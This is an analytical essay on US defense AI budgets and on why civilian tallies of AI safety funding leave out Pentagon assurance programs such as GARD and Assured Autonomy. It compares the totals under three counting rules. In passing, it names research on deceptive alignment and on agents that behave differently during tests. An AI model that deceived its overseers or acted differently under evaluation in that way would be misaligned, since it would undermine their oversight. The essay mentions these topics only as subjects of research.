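In April 2021 the department's Joint AI Center, the CDAO's predecessor, gave Congress an inventory of 685 projects and budget lines that included AI. The inventory had no dollar total because AI isn't a separate item in the budget, as GAO explained in a 2022 audit. It also left out classified work and anything paid for with operation and maintenance money, because the center didn't have those budget documents in fully machine-readable form.

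GAO also surveyed 39 defense organizations and found no consistent definition of AI or method for tracking it. The department's separate budget report on information technology doesn't track all of it either, because its rules exempt software inside weapons.

The inventory reflects differences in record-keeping as well as in how much AI each organization has. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives 80 projects for the Air Force and 33 for the Marine Corps. Forecast International's *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense* (2025) still used the inventory's count nearly four years later, putting the number of Pentagon AI projects at more than 685.

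The department has since adopted a common vocabulary for AI. It also gave the White House budget office a plan for recording AI investments. GAO closed its recommendation on that basis, without a completed count, and published totals still vary widely.

The largest keyword total comes from Deltek, a company that sells market research to government contractors. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) put the fiscal 2025 request at $20.9 billion, including $19.8 billion for research and development. Deltek counted the full budget of every investment that used AI "in part or in total," much like CSET's program-element method but across all stages of development and procurement. This is reasonable for a company looking for customers, since any of these programs might buy AI, but the total is far too high as a measure of AI spending.

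Deltek's method can also give the wrong trend. Its AI total fell by $2.4 billion between fiscal 2023 and 2025, while the number of AI-related programs rose. Much of the drop came from one or two large investments in each part of the department, and Deltek couldn't tell whether the money those investments lost had been for AI.

The department's own totals include fewer programs in some years and much more hardware in others. The table compares them with the other estimates. The fiscal 2027 figures come from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). The 2026 figure is less certain and comes from a company blog post, *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026).

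| Fiscal year | Source | Total, $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Official, cited by Konaev and colleagues | 0.9 | Joint AI Center and Project Maven, an image recognition program |
| 2020 | Konaev and colleagues, program-element estimate | 2.0 | Full budgets of matching S&T lines |
| 2020 | Konaev and colleagues, maximum | 4.1 | The same, plus matching projects and entries elsewhere |
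| 2021 | Official, cited by Konaev and colleagues | 0.8 | AI, with $1.7 billion more for autonomy |
| 2025 | Deltek | 20.9 | Every research or procurement investment that includes AI |
| 2026 | Almeida | 13.4 | AI and autonomous systems, mostly drones |
| 2027 | Department of War | 58.5 | AI and command-and-control networks, with $54.0 billion more for autonomy |

For fiscal 2020, the official figure and CSET's estimates probably overlap very little. The official figure covers two programs for putting AI into use, while CSET searched research lines from the services and DARPA. Adding the official figure to a CSET estimate might therefore be more accurate than choosing between them.

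Most of the 2026 total is for vehicles. Almeida attributes $9.4 billion of it to aerial drones and only $0.2 billion to AI and automation technologies, so the total depends far more on whether the definition includes drones than on how it treats AI research.

Figures in press reports are hard to match with the budget. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* reported that the Army wanted $486 million for "basic AI research and development" in fiscal 2026. Congress gave the Army $525 million that year for basic research on all subjects, and $17.0 million for the line with AI in its title. The $486 million must include later stages of work or subjects other than AI.

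Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* produces a different kind of total by counting federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. This count can include operation and maintenance spending that research budgets leave out, but it will miss a contract for a drone that uses AI if the contract's description doesn't mention the AI.

The official total for 2027 is more than 70 times the 2021 total, but most of the difference is computing infrastructure. The department is requesting $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers, secure data centers and extra commercial capacity. All of that is mandatory money, which is the least certain kind. Another $6.8 billion is for building AI into existing systems and work, and $2.3 billion is for two command-and-control programs.

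Research and development of AI methods accounts for $2.2 billion, less than 4 percent of the total. This category is closest to what Konaev and colleagues measured, and it is about the same size as their program-element estimate for 2020. The definitions differ too much to conclude that spending on AI research has stayed level, but comparing these two figures is more sensible than comparing the overall totals.

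The four listed parts add up to $57.3 billion, leaving $1.2 billion unexplained. In the same overview, the department promises money to evaluate its AI tools in real time and to test new autonomous systems, but gives no amount for either.

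## Why civilian counts of AI safety spending leave defense work out

Published totals of spending on AI safety research leave out almost all defense spending. Donors and applicants use these totals to see who funds what, and campaigners use them to argue that the world spends too little on safety.

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, compiled one of the best-known tallies, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), and updated it in January 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the crowdfunding platform Manifund, is a guide for people who want to apply for grants or give them. Manifund also runs Trace, a grant database it introduced in August 2026 with the post *Announcing Trace*. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field on the forum LessWrong, has the widest scope of these sources and includes government funding.

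| Tally | Period | Total | Defense money |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2024 | A little over $100 million | None |
| Manifund, bulletin | 2025 | About $566 million | None, but names one program |
| Manifund, Trace | 2003 to November 2026 | $3.5 billion | No defense source listed |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | 2005 to June 2026 | $763.6 million | $10.0 million |

Civilian counts of AI safety spending rarely include defense work. One total does include $10.0 million for DARPA's GARD program, which is 1.3 percent of that total.

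### How the tallies work

McAleese counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and leaves out subjects such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Most of the data come from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

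McAleese separately estimates the cost of safety work that has no grant funding. The estimate for the safety teams at four AI companies is about $32 million a year, which is the number of researchers multiplied by a typical salary, then doubled to cover overhead. Academic research adds about $1 million in a normal year and $11 million in 2023, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a program on safe learning systems. The overview has no line for defense. The total in the table comes from a 2025 New York Times article, republished by DT Next as *Future-proofing*, which attributes it to McAleese.

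The Manifund bulletin covers 13 funders, using their public grant lists and announcements and some private communications. It doesn't give a total, but the 2025 amounts add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving. Some of this money may be counted twice, because one funder on the list sometimes gives to another. The expected amounts for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion, but more than half of that is Coefficient's budget for catastrophic risks in general.

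Manifund's bulletin lists DARPA's AI Forge under "Not included." Abstracts for the program's second round were due on November 6, 2026, according to the bulletin, sooner than the planned six-month interval suggested. Manifund doesn't explain why AI Forge is on this list. The list also includes NVIDIA's promise of $250 million worth of computing time for research on the safety and security of AI agents, so being on it doesn't mean Manifund considers the work irrelevant. AI Forge started in 2026, so it couldn't have had any awards in the 2025 column.

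Trace is more automated. Software collects new data from many of the 25 sources Manifund lists, and an AI model assigns most of the subject labels. Manifund makes rough estimates for funders that publish no figures. Most of the sources are funders' own grant lists or tax filings, and the only government body among them is Britain's AI Security Institute.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* has the broadest rule for what counts as AI safety spending. Its total of $763.6 million consists of 79 itemized amounts, sorted into research directions that include robustness. Governments account for $339 million, or 44 percent. Some of the government entries, such as £100 million for the British institute, are announced program budgets rather than money already paid out.

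The GARD entry covers only fiscal 2024. DARPA's budget books list another $23.3 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and 2020, so even the one tally that includes defense counts less than a third of the easily found GARD money. The tally also lists AIxCC, a DARPA contest to find and fix software flaws with AI, and TrojAI, an intelligence agency's program on hidden backdoors in AI models. It gives no amounts for either program and leaves out Assured Autonomy.

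These omissions affect the history of AI safety funding as well as the total. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, nearly all of the field's money came from philanthropy through 2020, and government funding took off in 2023. But two DARPA programs, Assured Autonomy and GARD, together had $82.1 million in fiscal 2018 through 2020. They had $23.6 million in fiscal 2019, while McAleese cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Whether DARPA counts as an early funder of AI safety depends on how the field is defined.

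*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a much larger figure for US spending, $1 billion to $2 billion a year. It gives no source or definition, so readers can't tell whether the figure includes defense. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only $30 million across all years from the US civilian agencies it covers, so most of the $1 billion to $2 billion would have to come from donors, companies, defense or some combination.

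### What keeps defense work out

The simplest explanation is that the tallies don't draw on the records where defense research appears. McAleese analyzed grant databases, and Trace collects from similar ones. DARPA pays for research through contracts, grants and "other transactions," which are agreements exempt from many federal contracting rules. The amounts of these awards appear in budget books and in USAspending, the federal award database. None of the four tallies lists USAspending as a source.

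Civilian counts leave out defense work more because of the databases they use than because of the difference between grants and contracts. The University of Maryland calls its $3.1 million GARD award a grant, but a tally built from philanthropic grant lists would still miss it. Contracts add to the problem because they involve so much money. Brookings counted $7.2 billion committed through federal AI contracts in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. Most of that has nothing to do with safety, and someone would have to read the contract descriptions to find the part that does.

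SCSP (2024), a policy group concerned with technology and national security, found that federal AI research spending is hard to track, especially for individual programs, because agencies don't report it in a standard, timely way. An official series on AI research from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, tracks only nondefense investment from year to year. Someone could use that series to add government spending to a count of AI safety funding without realizing that it leaves out the Pentagon.

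#### Guides for applicants

The tallies also leave out defense work because of their purpose. Manifund's bulletin is for people who want to get funding, donate or work for a funder, and McAleese also wrote to help readers understand their funding opportunities. A project inside the Pentagon's test office is no use to most of these readers. An independent researcher in Berlin can apply to several of the funds in the bulletin but not to AI Forge, which accepts only US universities.

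A guide for applicants can reasonably leave out money that its readers can't get, but treating its amounts as a measure of all spending on the subject is a mistake.

#### Different words

Defense offices usually write about "assurance" or "trusted" systems rather than "safety" or "alignment." This difference in wording seems to matter less than one might expect. Manifund counts $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that now calls its safety program "Science of Trustworthy AI." *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts the British and American safety institutes, although both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The description of the NSF program that McAleese counts also uses the Pentagon's word, stating that a fixed set of tests provides "only limited assurance" under unprecedented conditions.

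People who already follow a funder will recognize its work under a new name, but vocabulary is more of an obstacle when they search for an unfamiliar program. A search of DARPA's budget books for "alignment" would probably miss Assured Autonomy and GARD, whose entries use phrases such as "continual assurance" and "adversarial attack."

#### Lines too large to count

Counting GARD's whole program element would have overstated the program's fiscal 2020 budget by a factor of 25, so an analyst with only the R-1 would do better to leave GARD out.

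But compilers do accept large, mixed-purpose sums from a familiar funder. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes most of Open Philanthropy's jump in technical safety funding in 2017 to a single $30 million grant for OpenAI's general support. OpenAI could use that money for research to make its models more capable as well as for safety. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million in total, although itemized grants account for only 9 percent of this.

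The size of a program element is an obstacle only for people who stop at the R-1, because the budget books also list individual programs, with amounts similar to large philanthropic grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* may have included GARD because DefenseScoop had already reported its budget separately. The paper's figure of $10 million for fiscal 2024 matches DefenseScoop's.

#### Secrecy

The Pentagon published yearly amounts for Assured Autonomy, most of GARD's funding and the Test Resource Management Center's project on testing autonomy and AI, so secrecy can't explain why they are missing from civilian counts.

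The Defense Department keeps some of its work classified. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* uses a broader NITRD report that includes Defense Department and DARPA funding, but notes that the report excludes classified programs.

Civilian funders keep some of their giving private too. According to Manifund, a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't appear in Coefficient's public database. The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly totals, so the bulletin uses an estimate for 2025 and a figure from private communications for 2026. Someone who knows the manager of a small fund can ask how much it gave, but that won't work for a classified program.

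#### Narrow definitions

The definition of safety explains why some tallies leave out defense work, but it doesn't explain the omission in others. McAleese wants to measure work on risks from advanced AI, which the overview describes as more neglected and more important in the long term. Research on a drone that mistakes a truck for a boat falls outside that definition unless it also applies to much more capable systems. But Manifund's bulletin has no formal definition, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes robustness as a safety direction.

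McAleese's treatment of NSF shows the line isn't strict in practice. McAleese read the NSF program's synopsis as covering adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, interpretability and perhaps deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals. DARPA's GARD program was about adversarial robustness, and the monitors in its Assured Autonomy program were a form of anomaly detection. If these two programs had come up in the same search, they might have been hard to exclude.

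The source records therefore explain the omission of defense work better than the definition does. McAleese's rule could justify leaving out most of that work, but the overview doesn't consider it and then reject it.

### Should defense assurance count?

People who compile tallies of AI safety spending rarely argue directly about whether defense work should count. The reader has to infer their positions from what they include and from what they and others write about safety in general.

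One argument for including defense work is that it shares methods with civilian research. A technique that detects unfamiliar images can help a drone or a hospital scanner, and a proof about a neural network holds regardless of who funded it. It would be odd to count a university's work on adversarial robustness as safety research when NSF funds it but not when DARPA does. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes GARD, and McAleese counted the NSF program after reading about its research topics. Both choices are consistent with this view.

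The best argument for leaving defense work out is that research on the same subject isn't necessarily useful against the risks in question. McAleese had the same difficulty with academic work. The upper estimate for academia, which includes researchers outside effective altruism, was $64 million a year, and the lower one was $220,000. McAleese settled on about $1 million, near the bottom of that range. An equally strict judgment would remove nearly all of the defense money.

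The overview also describes an estimate of academia's contribution that discounts loosely related work instead of leaving it out. Academia does so much research on transparency, robustness and similar subjects that, even after a heavy discount, the estimate puts its contribution at about the same level as effective altruism's. The same method could apply to defense. One tenth is an arbitrary share to count, as is zero, but a tenth of the test center's autonomy project for fiscal 2022 through 2024 would be $16.7 million, not far below the $20 million that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives for NSF.

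The case for counting DARPA's GARD and Assured Autonomy programs as AI safety spending is stronger because they published tools openly. The case is weaker for the test offices, which describe their tools in budget books but publish few results. A rule that required public results would include much of DARPA's work and leave out most of the test offices' work.

#### Safer for whom?

Critics can object that the aim of this work is a more usable weapon. DARPA openly wants AI Forge to speed up adoption, and a drone that can find trucks through dust is more dangerous to the people in them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also accuses AI developers of "safety revisionism," which means replacing established safety terms and methods with vague alternatives that help the military adopt AI faster while accepting more risk. If that is right, anyone tallying safety spending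 should be careful about accepting the word "safety" from people who want a system approved.

But the paper argues that defense systems, including those built on foundation models, must meet established assurance standards. In its summary of the paper, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls capability evaluations and red teaming a "weak substitute" for the existing frameworks of test, evaluation, verification and validation. If so, some of the $96.7 million that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists for evaluations might do little to show that a weapon is fit for use. The institute doesn't address funding tallies, so this is an inference from its position.

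Civilian tallies also include work that makes a product more usable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces how it became a standard way to prepare commercial language models. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing it and counts the cost of company safety teams. A tally that includes this work shouldn't exclude research just because it makes a drone fit to fly.

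The harder part of the objection is that a weapon may kill people when it works properly, while a chatbot company doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Research that keeps software from mistaking a school bus for a tank protects civilians, but research that helps it find more tanks is harder to call safety work. Both may use the same test images and appear in the same budget entry, so an analyst who wanted to count only the first kind would seldom find a separate amount for it.

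#### Different machines

Much of the older defense work concerned systems unlike today's frontier models. Assured Autonomy dealt with vehicles, and GARD's best-known examples were image recognizers. McAleese's focus on advanced AI is a principled reason to leave such work out, because a proof that small changes in an image won't alter its label is little help in predicting whether a general-purpose agent will deceive its operator.

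This objection is much weaker for newer programs. The Pentagon now buys access to commercial generative models, and AI Forge's research agenda covers agents that may have their own goals or behave differently during tests, so it is hard to justify excluding the program for the kind of systems it studies. Whether to count GARD on the same grounds depends on how much of its research still applies to newer models, which its budget can't show.

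#### Money that would be spent anyway

The Pentagon would test drones even if nobody worried about an AI catastrophe. That could be a reason to exclude the cost of those tests from AI safety spending, because the money doesn't reflect any decision to reduce that risk.

A donor, though, has reason to count defense work that would be funded anyway, because choosing between robustness and another subject requires knowing what others will spend. If DARPA is already paying twenty groups to defend image recognizers, another $1 million may achieve more elsewhere. McAleese, who prefers neglected work, also counts company safety teams, even though companies would probably pay for many of those researchers anyway.

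The objection is more persuasive when a tally is used as evidence of what governments believe. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter by Lee, compares $0.1 billion for AI safety with $800 billion for the US military. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military must also believe the risk is 8,000 times smaller. Any defense spending on AI assurance is on the military side of this comparison. Moving $100 million of it to the safety side would cut the ratio to about 4,000 to 1.

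Lee has a good reason not to move it. Money for making drones dependable is poor evidence that policymakers fear a catastrophe from AI. (Readers of the letter raised a more basic problem, that the right ratio of spending also depends on how much each extra dollar would help.)

A separate column for defense would serve most of these purposes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* already treats venture capital this way, reporting $268.5 million invested in safety companies separately from grants because investors expect a return. A defense column could likewise show the money without implying that the Pentagon shares a charity's aims.

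### One total under three rules

The $763.6 million in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is a suitable base for a test, because it covers many years and accepts announced program budgets. The table adds defense amounts to it under three rules:

- The *narrow* rule counts only research programs whose main purpose is AI assurance or robustness, and which released tools to the public.
- The *middle* rule adds projects for testing AI and autonomous systems, along with the Responsible AI budget line of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.
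- The *wide* rule replaces a program's own amount with the full budget of its program element, in years for which the earlier sections give that budget.

| Defense work, by fiscal year | Narrow, $ million | Middle, $ million | Wide, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD, 2019 and 2020 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Assured Autonomy, 2018 to 2020 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 827.9 |
| Autonomy and AI test project, 2022 to 2024 | – | 167.4 | 1,780.9 |
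| Responsible AI line, 2023 to 2025 | – | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| **Added to the tally** | **82.1** | **283.8** | **2,666.4** |
| **New total** | **845.7** | **1,047.4** | **3,430.1** |
| Defense share of the new total | 11% | 28% | 78% |

The first row leaves out GARD's $10.0 million for fiscal 2024 because the tally already includes it, but the shares at the bottom count it. In the wide column, the Assured Autonomy row uses the program's own $15.7 million for 2018 and the full budget of DARPA's information technology line for 2019 and 2020. The amounts mix requests, estimates and actual spending. Several known programs, including AIQ, ANSR and SABER, are missing because their yearly amounts are not established.

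The wide rule adds 32 times as much money as the narrow one, but only 11 percent of what it adds could be connected with AI assurance under the middle rule. Most of the rest went to other subjects, such as hypersonic missile tests, electronic warfare and network security, so the wide total is useless as an estimate of safety spending.

The narrow and middle rules are both defensible. The narrow one suits a comparison with civilian research, because the programs it counts published tools that other researchers could use. The middle one is closer to the full meaning of AI assurance, but more than a quarter of its $283.8 million total comes from a single decision by Congress, which added $76.3 million to the test project in fiscal 2023. Some of the project's money went to computers, which a stricter analyst might leave out.

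Strict use of McAleese's definition would probably remove GARD too and lower the original total to $753.6 million.

The defense share also depends on which civilian total is used as the base. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* itemizes only $176.8 million in grants from Open Philanthropy for its whole history, while Manifund found $409 million from the same funder, under its new name, in 2025 alone. With Trace's $3.5 billion as the base, the defense share would be 3 percent under the narrow rule, 8 percent under the middle rule and 43 percent under the wide one. This assumes that Trace includes none of the defense money, as its list of sources suggests.

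Adding defense work to civilian counts of AI safety spending would not change some arguments. The economist Charles Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of US economic output each year on reducing AI risk could be justified. DT Next puts that 1 percent at about $300 billion. Even the wide estimate of the omitted defense work, which covers eight years, is less than 1 percent of that annual sum.

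The rule matters far more for a ranking of funders. In fiscal 2023, the test project alone had $99.0 million, including money added by Congress. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety at the time, spent about $46 million on it that year. Under the middle rule, the Defense Department's total would be larger than any funder's itemized total in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Under the narrow rule, it would still be larger than that of every government body except Britain's AI Security Institute.
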